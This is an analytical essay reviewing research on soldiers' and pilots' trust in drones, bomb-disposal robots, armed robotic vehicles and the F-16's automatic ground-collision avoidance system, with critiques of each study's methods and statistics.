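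A doubling can miss that threshold when few people are involved. Suppose 60 of 450 respondents had above-average contact, and 10% of them preferred drones, compared with about 5% of the others. That would be 6 people in the first group and 20 in the second, with a p-value of about .13. The survey therefore does not rule out that contact matters a good deal.

The result is weak evidence that contact matters, however. If there are no real effects, four independent comparisons have an almost 40% chance of producing at least one p-value of .1146 or lower. Controllers who already liked drones may also have been more inclined to call the crews.

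These results count against the idea that a little experience would have removed the distrust, but they don't show whether controllers learned from what they saw. The researchers counted controllers as experienced whether their drone strikes had gone well or badly. To test for learning, they would have needed to know how many successes and failures each controller had witnessed.

### What controllers did in combat

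Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, compare the survey with the combat record. Several of them had flown the Predator or the Reaper, the main armed US drones, so they knew the work but also had a reputation to defend. They argue that if trust means willingness to use an aircraft, controllers clearly trusted drones. In the battle against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to need the ground commander's explicit permission. Some were within 25 metres of those forces.

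The Sirte figure is good evidence that troops would accept drone strikes very near themselves. But it is a share of Reaper strikes, so it cannot show which aircraft controllers preferred for danger-close strikes. Suppose Reapers made 100 strikes, 70 of them danger close, while crewed aircraft made 700 danger-close strikes. Controllers would then have used crewed aircraft for 91% of danger-close strikes, which is about what one would expect from the survey.

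Manbij, in Syria, is a better case because the comparison covers every aircraft. Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles there, about 40% of all coalition air strikes. But controllers may have used drones because they were available, since a Reaper can circle for a long time and is often overhead when the shooting starts.

Anderson and colleagues reply to this kind of doubt by arguing that if controllers had merely tolerated drones, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more fighters became available. Instead, it rose from about 7% of Air Force strikes in 2015 to 9% in 2016. But the fighting also became more urban in those years. The Hellfire missiles that drones carry have a small warhead, which can kill an enemy in an alley without killing friendly troops nearby. The bombs that fighters usually carry might kill both. The increase supports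 the view that controllers match the aircraft to the job, but it is also compatible with controllers still preferring a pilot overhead for any given job.

The survey also left out a common option, in which the controller uses both kinds of aircraft together. On more than 1,500 occasions, a drone crew used a laser to guide a weapon that a fighter had dropped.

The sample has problems too. It includes joint fires observers, who are not allowed to direct air strikes and so don't make the final choice. Their opinions are still informed, since Wilson, Hopson and colleagues (2017) note in *JTAC/JFO Team Training Effectiveness in a Simulation-based Environment* that controllers sometimes rely on them for timely and accurate targeting information. According to Anderson and colleagues, roughly half of Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, and they may have favoured those aircraft. The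 researchers also used snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest further respondents, so they may have reached groups of friends who thought alike. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for US controllers in general, but these biases would have to be very large to turn a minority into a majority of that size.

Macdonald and Schneider had answered Askonas and Howard two months before Anderson and colleagues wrote. They granted that their results were a snapshot that might be out of date, but denied having recommended that pilots risk their lives to reassure troops. They also said they had wanted to know where the preferences came from and had never asked whether they were correct.

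Anderson and colleagues object that a study with this aim cannot explain why troops distrust drones. This seems too strong, because researchers can discover what causes a belief without knowing whether it is true. A more serious problem is that crewed aircraft and drones in 2014 differed in several ways besides the danger to the pilot, including the view from the aircraft, the weapons and the crew training.

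### Whether the preference was a mistake

Nobody can call the preference under-trust without knowing how well each kind of aircraft performed. Macdonald and Schneider did not measure this, and other evidence is mixed.

The most relevant figures come from Askonas and Howard, who found only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone hitting US troops by mistake, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They acknowledge that there were more crewed aircraft, which could explain the difference. Suppose that crewed aircraft caused 24 such incidents and that drones made 7% of all strikes throughout, as they did in 2015. If the two were equally safe per strike, drones would have caused about two incidents. There would then be a nearly even chance of finding one or none, so the record fits equal safety about as well as it fits an advantage for drones.

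In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf estimate that a drone strike was roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than a strike by a crewed aircraft, though they admit that no data source on the subject is wholly reliable. But a high rate of civilian deaths need not mean a high rate of friendly fire. The targets may differ, and in close air support a controller near the fighting can warn the crew where friendly troops are.

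Controllers also had purely practical reasons for preferring a crewed aircraft. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the "soda straw" problem. A drone pilot sees sharp video of a small area but not the wider scene, while a pilot in a cockpit can take in the battlefield much faster. This matters most when friend and enemy are close together, the situation in which almost 90% of respondents wanted a crewed aircraft. The think tank concludes that better drones could remove many of the troops' concerns.

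The critics, Anderson and colleagues, also report that since September 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters received. They offer poor training as one possible explanation for the attitudes of 2014 and say that crews have trained to much higher standards since then. If poor training did make crews worse at close air support, the controllers who preferred fighters were responding to a real difference, and their low trust in drones was justified.

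The survey therefore does not show whether controllers' trust was too low, too high or about right. A direct test would need success and friendly-fire rates for both kinds of aircraft on similar danger-close missions, along with controllers' estimates of those rates.

### From remote pilots to autonomous aircraft

Both sets of critics stress that drones have human pilots. A controller talks to a Reaper crew by voice, as with a fighter pilot, and Anderson and colleagues think the controller is teaming with the crew and only using the aircraft. Shantae, a remote crew member quoted in Creech Air Force Base's *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives*, dislikes the word "drone" for this reason and says "it takes a human to work with humans".

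The survey is about trust in people at a distance, and whether it applies to AI depends on why controllers disliked the distance. They may have worried that a pilot in no danger would be careless. That would give them no more reason to distrust software than to distrust a motion sensor, although they might still feel uneasy. Or they may have wanted support from someone who cared whether they lived. An autonomous aircraft would then be worse than a Reaper, whose crew can care about them from a distance.

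Later surveys on autonomous weapons do not resolve the question. For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 about such weapons, and a significant majority were unwilling to deploy with them. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) presented this as evidence that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders. But cadets are still in training, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience. Autonomous weapons also operate with no human in danger and no human in control, and the cadets may have objected to either.

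Human control probably matters in its own right, since senior US officers surveyed for Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* trusted AI systems more when a human supervised them. To separate the effect of human control from that of danger to the pilot, researchers could offer controllers the same aircraft with a pilot aboard, with a remote pilot, and with software alone, all with the same record of hits and friendly fire. They would also need to ask how often controllers expected each version to succeed, in case some did not believe the record. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of removing the danger, and comparing the last two would show the effect of removing the human.

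## Soldiers and ground robots

Air controllers seldom met the drone crews they worked with, but bomb-disposal technicians may work with the same robot for months, washing it, repairing it and sending it towards bombs they would otherwise have to approach themselves. If familiarity makes soldiers like a machine without teaching them when it will fail, these technicians should be fond of their robots and trust them too much.

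### What bomb-disposal technicians said about their robots

Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for *The Quiet Professional*, her doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. They were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, and 15 were in the Army. Carpenter found many of them through other participants and talked to each for about 40 minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. She asked 12 standard questions, including how the team divided work with the robot, how the technicians felt about the robot they had worked with longest, and what a robot is.

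Technicians drove these robots by remote control and used their cameras and mechanical arms to inspect or dismantle bombs. The robots therefore had little of an AI teammate's autonomy, though some teams treated them rather like members.

All 23 participants defined a robot as a tool, a machine or some kind of device, but many also named their robots. Brady (a pseudonym, as are Wade and Connor) called his Elly and said "C'mon honey" to it while using it to take bombs apart. Wade's was called Fido. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the junior member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle with.

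Names like these are weak evidence of affection. Connor said naming the robots was a way to be funny and keep morale up. Jed, a Navy team leader, recalled that a younger team had named its robots, while an older team had never thought of it.

When a bomb destroyed his robot, Jed was angry, partly because he was now one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy, and glad that it was the robot and not his team. Ben told of a friend's robot that blew up in Iraq. The next day a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" Ben said there was a sense of loss, but nothing close to what he would feel if a friend were wounded.

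Some press accounts made the bond sound much stronger. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love* introduced the study as revealing that soldiers "fall in love with their robots" and hold funerals for them. Armstrong, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, quotes Carpenter as saying that technicians would "say they had a funeral for it", which may have been a joke, like the sign. In another story, soldiers buried a robot with medals and a 21-gun salute. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* traces that story to a Reddit comment. Even if these anecdotes are true, they don't show how common such funerals are or whether the mourners had thought the robot reliable. Several technicians Carpenter interviewed dismissed the idea of being attached to a robot.

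Technicians complained about the robots even when they liked them. Jeremy, an Army team leader, liked them a lot and credited them with saving many lives, but he told Carpenter that "you always have problems with them". When he reviewed the transcript, he asked her to change "always" to "can". Mino had little confidence in his robot because its batteries died and it swerved into walls. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration", because it often lost its radio link and sometimes spun in circles.

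Carpenter had no record of how often the robots failed, and a remark that its speaker softens from "always" to "can" is a poor substitute. Her study therefore cannot show whether the technicians trusted their robots too much or too little, but it gives some reason to doubt that affection keeps operators from seeing a machine's faults.

The technicians also learned how a particular robot handled by working with it. Brady said that each one had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that if he lost a robot after four months he would have to "learn a whole new robot". But an operator can know how a robot handles without knowing when it will fail. When Carpenter asked Aaron why his robot spun in circles, he didn't know, and said it "just happens to robots occasionally". An operator in his position knows that failures happen but not how to predict them. That knowledge may keep his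 general level of trust about right, but it does not help him decide whether to send the robot on a particular job.

### Affection, belief and reluctance to lose the robot

Affection for a robot, belief that it works and reluctance to lose it are easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others. Only the belief can be wrong about the robot's reliability. Reluctance to lose a robot may come from affection, but it can also have practical reasons that don't depend on liking the robot. Brady did not want to learn a new machine, and Jed did not want to approach the next bomb himself.

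Suppose a team has an old robot that succeeds in 70% of jobs and a spare that succeeds in 60%. The technicians know both figures, but they send the spare because they can't bear to lose the old one. This lowers their chance of success by ten percentage points. An observer who inferred trust from use would wrongly conclude that they under-trusted the old robot. Better information about its reliability would not change their choice.

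Reluctance to send a robot should matter much less when the alternative is to send a person. Suppose a technician who walks up to a bomb has a 1% chance of dying. A robot succeeds 70% of the time, explosions destroy it 10% of the time, and the technician goes only if it fails. Over 1,000 bombs, sending the robot first loses about 100 robots and saves seven lives, so holding it back would make sense only if the operator valued about 14 robots more than a colleague's life.

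That may be why Carpenter's interviewees reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. The Christian Science Monitor described an "unfettered willingness" to send robots into minefields, but Brady's answer was "yes and no". He would always risk a robot before a person, but he would rather not lose a robot he knew well. The interviews don't show what technicians do when no life is at stake, for example when they choose between two robots.

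Carpenter still worried that operators might hesitate to risk a robot, especially once robots looked more like people or animals. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she said, as Armstrong reports. Laboratory experiments can test whether appearance has this effect by varying a robot's features. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented Carpenter's worry as her conclusion, but it is better described as a hypothesis, since her dissertation leaves the effect on decisions to further research.

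The technicians' denials are not strong evidence either. People whose job is to put lives before equipment would be embarrassed to admit that they had hesitated over a robot, and they might not have noticed hesitating. A better test would be to record which robot the operators sent on each job and how likely they thought each robot was to succeed. If they held back the robot they rated highest, doubts about its reliability could not be the reason.

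### Crews with armed robotic vehicles

The US Army has also studied crews who operate larger, armed robots. Its Wingman programme paired a crew in one Humvee with an armed, uncrewed Humvee. In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines became the first troops to operate the system, at Fort Benning in Georgia. In each crew, one person drove the robot, another aimed and fired its gun, and a commander authorised each engagement. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) collected the crews' comments in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*.

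The crews said that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust in it, and that they felt unsafe with the gun because it was unreliable. The researchers had no trust ratings, but they listed the problems on each run, and the crews' wariness seems warranted by that record. Technical errors occurred on 13 of 15 runs. The gun misfired several times, shot too high once and, on another run, kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch.

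Some apparent malfunctions were intended. The gun could jerk upwards when the gunner disarmed it and then pressed the palm switch. Engineers had programmed this movement but had not expected crews to disarm the gun between targets. A crew that knew the cause could have predicted the movement. Aaron lacked this kind of knowledge about his spinning robot. The comments are also weak evidence about trust in AI, because the crews aimed the gun by remote control throughout and did not use its automatic targeting.

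Trust was much higher in a simulation of the same system. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, recruited 28 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to work in pairs. One cadet drove the simulated robot and the other fired its gun, while a retired master gunner played the commander. After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair engaged five targets that stayed up for 100 seconds each, then five that stayed up for 50 seconds each.

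After less than an hour with the system, the cadets rated their trust, confidence and readiness on seven-point scales. Most of the averages were between 5.3 and 5.8, but trust in the automated weapon averaged only about 4.5. The headline of the U.S. Army's announcement, *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, overstates the results, since the researchers did not measure whether the AI trusted the cadets. The simulated gun could not hurt anyone, which removed much of the vulnerability that Lee and See consider essential to trust.

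The researchers scored performance by the Army's gunnery rules, under which a crew needs 70 out of 100 points to qualify on an engagement. The 12 pairs with reported scores qualified on 58 of 120 engagements. Their average score was 61 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .613). Their confidence in the team's use of the self-driving system rose by half a point.

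The cadets' extra confidence may have been justified, even though their scores did not improve. They had only half as long to hit each target in the second exercise, so they had probably become more skilful. The scores also don't measure the software's reliability, because they reflect the combined performance of the cadets and the software. A low score could result from a slow gunner as easily as from a bad machine.

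To study cohesion, Schaefer and colleagues correlated the cadets' answers to different questions, separately for drivers and gunners. A positive correlation therefore means that drivers who gave high marks on one question tended to give high marks on another. It does not show whether the driver and gunner in a pair agreed, or whether they felt close to each other or to the robot.

The Army then tried larger vehicles with a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robots built on the chassis of an older armoured carrier, as Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) asked the robots' crews to rate their agreement with statements about the vehicle from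 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The averages were all below the neutral score of 4.

| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Average rating by robot operators | Average rating by robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The same crews shot fairly well. Three of the four qualified on at least six of seven engagements, and together they qualified on 23 of 28. The weakest crew, which was also the least experienced, fell short because it found and engaged targets too slowly.

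High scores combined with low trust do not show that the soldiers trusted the automation too little. They chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training, so the scores partly reflect how well they managed without it. Their choice is not clear evidence of distrust either, because the vehicle had to drive slowly in autonomous mode for safety reasons, and an operator who trusted it completely might still have taken the controls to get somewhere faster. To judge whether trust was too low, the researchers would have needed to count how often the automation failed when crews used it.

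The operators, who drove the robots, gave lower ratings than the gunners on every quality. Perhaps they had learned more about the driving system's faults by working with it more closely. But the robot crews had only eight soldiers, so one or two unusually sceptical drivers could account for much of the gap.

The gunners also rated the self-driving system poorly, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners were relying on the system's reputation within their own vehicle. Their low opinion could still have been warranted if the operators would have described a better system more favorably.

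Brewer and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in what crews said to one another. In transcripts of four gunnery runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 4% of the language on the lowest-scoring run and 6% to 8% on the others. They propose that such words may indicate both effectiveness and trust. Effectiveness seems more likely, because a crew that spots more targets has more to say about seeing them.

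Technical problems with the displays and the many features still under development probably explain many of the low ratings. Even so, AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reported mostly positive reviews from Army officials and non-commissioned officers. The two findings are compatible, since someone can believe that robotic vehicles are worth developing and still not trust the prototype. High trust would have been more worrying at that stage, since the next experiment was "designed to expose the vulnerabilities of the current prototypes", as an Army officer put it in the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*.

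The Wingman and Fort Carson studies mainly concern whether soldiers believed the machine worked. The researchers asked whether the vehicle was safe or trustworthy, not whether soldiers liked it or would mind losing it. Carpenter's interviews are better evidence of affection for robots and reluctance to lose them, but they contain no ratings or failure rates. The interviews and the two studies cover different soldiers and different robots, so they can't be combined to show that soldiers love robots they distrust.

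### A trust survey for AI weapons

Ordinary trust questionnaires may miss what matters to soldiers in battle. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out to build a questionnaire for AI weapons, as part of a Pentagon effort that began in 2023. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. For part of the work, researchers joined soldiers for a month, from before their training on the equipment until after mock battles, and recorded them with body cameras and microphones.

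The survey asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier who looks out for them. Its questions covered tasks such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding shooting friendly troops. This brings the survey closer to what soldiers say they need from one another, but it also makes the answers harder to interpret. A soldier who prefers the buddy may think the machine would miss more attackers, or may just want company from someone who cares.

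The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to vary together. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. None of these three concerned affection for the device or reluctance to lose it. The fourth group made little sense, because it contained positive questions about trust but was negatively related to the rest. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions, including some that combined two questions in one.

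Their live-fire event came closer to testing whether trust follows performance. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones that dropped training rounds, and the drones' success varied between groups. The soldiers filled in questionnaires before training, after training and after using the drone. If the groups' trust ratings began at similar levels and then diverged in line with the performance each group saw, that would be good evidence that performance had changed their trust. However, the paper reports no trust ratings, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

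## F-16 pilots and the automatic ground-collision system

Unlike the prototypes that crews rated at Fort Carson, which still had many faults, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a finished product. It takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Auto-GCAS does one fixed job and nobody presents it as a member of the crew, so it is not an AI teammate in the full sense. But pilots' lives can depend on it, and they can override it or switch it off. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) asked pilots about the system for three years.

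### How the system works

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high acceleration, lost track of which way is up, or fixed their attention on something else. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA. Older systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings are prone to false alarms and that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one.

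Auto-GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and continuously compares it with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). It then returns control to the pilot. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when the pull-up begins.

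Engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety, to help decide how late the system should act. They then set it to act 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

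The designers wanted the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a system that acted earlier would have more room to recover but would also interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

### Why an unneeded activation costs trust

An activation is a "nuisance" if it begins before the pilot thinks it necessary. It abruptly interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, perhaps in combat or close to another aircraft. Because emergencies are rare, nuisance activations can easily outnumber rescues. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 250 hours a year, and two would hit the ground each year without the system. If the system also activates needlessly once every 10,000 hours, pilots will experience 15 nuisance activations and two rescues a year. Most pilots who have experienced an activation would then have experienced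 only nuisance ones.

Pilots may also see little benefit for themselves. Several test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would help their fellow pilots, but did not mention their own safety. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots. Pilots who never expect to need rescuing would see no benefit to offset an unneeded activation.

Pilots can misjudge whether an activation was needed. A disoriented pilot may believe the aircraft is level when it is diving, and so think a correct activation was unneeded. To count unneeded activations accurately, researchers would have to use flight data to work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground without the system.

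### What test pilots thought before the system entered service

Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983, and pilots at first met it with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety. Pilots resisted it even though a crash would destroy the system along with the pilot, which suggests that sharing a danger is not enough to earn trust.

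Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the F-16's automatic ground-collision system. Some said they had trusted the system before using it because they thought highly of the people who built it. The pilots were also more inclined to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did. That preference is sensible if the other pilot has tested the machine, but an engineer may know more about how the software fails.

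Some opinions of the system could not have tracked its reliability because they were about other machines. The researchers heard gossip that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system.

Eleven of the test pilots marked their trust on a graph against how capable they thought the system was. They placed their early trust well below the line where the two would match, and their later trust only slightly below it. Both figures came from the pilots, so the graph doesn't show whether their trust matched the system's actual reliability. A pilot who believed the system worked 90% of the time and trusted it slightly less would appear slightly too cautious, even if it actually worked only 60% of the time. The test pilots had also helped develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues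 warn that this may have made them too positive about it.

### Three years of surveys and interviews

The Air Force began fielding the system on its F-16s in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that in April 2015 researchers sent out a survey and planned visits to bases including Hill in Utah, Aviano in Italy and Osan in South Korea. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises their findings from 2015 to 2018.

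| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Pilots' knowledge | Little, with much confusion | Increasing | System part of pilot training |
| Stories | Good and bad, with one early save | Saves widely known, including a student's | Video of the student's save "kind of legendary" |
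| Errors and unneeded activations | Many early errors | Growing concern about a new kind of nuisance | A fix on its way |

The activation rate is the share of pilots who reported ever experiencing an activation. In the first survey, it was about 12% of the 142 pilots, or roughly 17 people. The later percentages presumably count the same thing, so their rise does not mean that the system was activating more often. If 10% of the pilots who have never had an activation get one each year, the share who have had one will be 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. Most of the increase could therefore come from pilots spending longer with the system.

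These percentages also don't show how many activations were correct. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force had confirmed only three saves in the whole fleet by early 2016, so at least 14 of those 17 pilots must have experienced something other than a confirmed save. Some may have had an unneeded activation, and others a close call from which they would have recovered anyway. Whether the pilots' experience should have raised or lowered their trust depends on how many belonged to each group, which is unknown.

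Some units flew with the system off in the first year, or turned it off for formation flying. This is the study's clearest evidence about reliance, but it does not prove that pilots trusted the system too little. Leaving it off for whole flights is harder to justify, but turning it off in formation might be wise even for a pilot who trusts it to prevent crashes, because a sudden pull-up next to another aircraft could cause a collision.

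### Reputation and the student's rescue

The test community's good reputation helped pilots trust the system from the start. Air Combat Command reports that testers ran it through 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Pilots had reason to give the testers' endorsement weight, since an unreliable system would probably have failed those tests.

Errors early in the system's service created uncertainty. Lyons notes that technical information and pilots' beliefs about the cause of an error were important here. Pilots who know that a particular faulty part causes unwanted pull-ups can distrust aircraft with that fault and keep trusting the others, but they can't make that distinction if they hear only that the system "went crazy."

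On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising air combat with the Arizona Air National Guard. He rolled, pulled hard and passed out, without the tunnel vision that usually warned him. His instructor, flying another F-16, told him several times to recover. Ocho woke to see the ground coming up fast and pulled on the stick, but the automatic ground-collision system had already started the recovery. It was the system's fourth confirmed save. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that Aviation Week published the recording from his head-up display that September.

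Lyons calls this save and its video the "tipping point" in the second year. Another save, of a student and an instructor, "sealed the deal" in the third. A recording is better evidence than a story pilots retell from memory, because nobody can embellish it. The second-year video also showed the system working in ordinary service with an unconscious person at the controls.

But a few saves cannot establish how reliable a system is. A system that worked in only two out of three emergencies would still have about a one-in-five chance of saving four pilots out of four. The 1,670 test recoveries were much stronger evidence that the manoeuvre worked, and testers had finished them in 2010, four years before pilots in the first survey had the system. If Lyons is right about the tipping point, a dramatic event persuaded more pilots than the long test record had. Pilots may not have known about the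 tests, since they knew little about the system in the first year.

Stories of saves are also a biased sample of what the system does. A save brings official confirmation, press coverage and sometimes a video, while an unneeded activation may bring only a complaint to the maintenance crew. The stories of saves would therefore be the same even if unneeded activations doubled. The bias did not always favour the system, since bad stories circulated in the first year, but by the third year the stories everybody knew were about rescues.

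### What else changed

Trust might have risen even without the video, because pilots learned more about the system each year and it became part of the training curriculum. From the second year, instructors had them use PARS, which lets a pilot trigger a recovery at will. This showed pilots what the manoeuvre felt like and that the aircraft could perform it, but not whether the system would detect a danger they had missed.

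Pilots may have learned more from the chevrons. A pilot diving towards a target on the ground can see how close the system estimates the danger to be and compare this with their own judgement. They can do this on every dive, without the system activating, and learn when it will intervene. Pilots have few other sources of repeated evidence about whether it would intervene too soon. In the first year they already said that the chevrons made the system more predictable, and by the third they were using the chevrons in training for gun attacks on ground targets.

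In the third year, nearly all pilots trusted the system, although about two-thirds had still never experienced an activation. Most pilots must therefore have based their trust on training, the chevrons, PARS or what other people told them.

Engineers were also improving the system with the researchers' help. Lyons told an Air Force writer, in an article republished by MilitarySpot, that the team tried to find out when the system interfered with pilots and told the people responsible for it. If the changes made the system better, pilots were right to trust it more. But trust became very high before the fix for the new nuisance had arrived. Pilots may have coped with this nuisance because they could predict it and override the system. If so, their trust was usefully selective, since they trusted the system in general but knew when not to.

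Lyons names performance as the main driver of trust in the second year, but performance, stories, training and familiarity all changed together, so three yearly measurements cannot separate their effects. Researchers could have learned more by surveying some squadrons just before they saw the video and others just after, or by comparing pilots who had experienced an activation with those who had not.

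### Whether pilots trusted the system appropriately

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system "appropriately". It cited their healthy scepticism, their habit of blaming hardware for faults, and their attention to reliable performance such as saved lives. This evidence suggests that the pilots reasoned sensibly, but it does not show that their trust matched the system's reliability.

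To tell whether pilots' trust matched the system's reliability, the researchers needed to compare trust with how often the system activated when it should and when it should not. Lyons notes that activations outside testing were "largely unknown" before the study. The team gave activation data to others in the Air Force, but its published findings do not compare trust with a rate of correct or unneeded activations. Lyons's remark that the system "does not interfere very often" is not specific enough to serve as a rate.

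The test record measures only part of the system's reliability. By the 3/n rule, 1,670 recoveries without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.2%, if the tests represent conditions in service. But testers flew about 16 recoveries per flight, so they were clearly triggering the system on purpose. Their record shows that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but gives much less evidence about how often the system activates needlessly on an ordinary flight. The often-quoted figure of 98% is a design goal. According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98% of past accidents.

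A pilot may be right to blame a sensor rather than the software, but that alone does not make the pilot's trust appropriate, because the aircraft will pull up needlessly either way. The diagnosis helps only if pilots can tell when the sensor is faulty or mechanics can replace it. Ho and colleagues were also surprised that pilots said activations did not hurt the system's reputation. Pilots may have thought most activations were justified, or their opinion of the system may have become so hard to change that it would not have fallen even if the system got worse.

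The survey results also give some reason to doubt the conclusion. In the first year, trust varied greatly among pilots flying with much the same system. Unless the system was far less reliable in some units than in others, some of these pilots must have trusted it too much or too little. Part of the variation came from what is known as the perfect automation schema, a person's general expectation that automation will work almost perfectly. That expectation concerns automation in general, so it cannot track the reliability of this system.

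Trust then rose from moderate to very high. It could have matched the system's reliability in both the first and third years only if the system had become much more reliable in between. The system may have improved somewhat, but trust more likely rose because pilots got better evidence that it was already reliable. If so, their moderate trust in 2015 was reasonable given what they knew, but lower than the system's reliability warranted.

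Part of the increase may also come from changes in who took part. Lyons estimates that the study sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. The first year's survey and interviews reached at most 310, so if the estimate counts individuals, at least 190 joined later. Others probably left, since survey responses fell from 142 to 77. For example, if 77 pilots had rated the system 6 out of 7 in the first year and 65 had rated it 4, the average would have been 5.1. If only the first group had answered in the third year, the average would have risen to 6 without anyone changing their mind. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the interviews show the same trend, but the study cannot show how much individual pilots' trust rose.

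The researchers also had a stake in the result. Their laboratory had helped develop the system, and Lachance wrote that they hoped for more favourable press as they worked "to improve trust". Improving trust is a good aim if trust is too low, but a study with that aim needs an independent measure of reliability even more than other studies do.

Pilots could also come to trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots expected it to change how pilots fly, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower with it. Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, because a pilot could use them to judge how low they could fly. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many emergencies to cancel out its benefit. If it prevents only 80%, five times as many would be enough. The 98% figure comes from accidents involving pilots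 who flew without the system, and it may not hold for pilots who take more risks because they have it.

### The record to 2026

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum at a conference on 2 December 2026, where she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The total had reached nine aircraft and ten pilots by May 2020, according to a company post that Defence Blog reproduced. Only three more aircraft were saved in the following six years, a much slower pace than before, though the company may not have updated its count.

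A slower pace of saves would not mean the system was getting worse, because their number depends on how often pilots get into trouble. To estimate the system's reliability in real emergencies, one would also have to count the aircraft that hit the ground with it switched on. Even if there had been none, 12 saves would leave considerable doubt, because a system that failed in one emergency out of five would still have about a 7% chance of saving all 12 aircraft.

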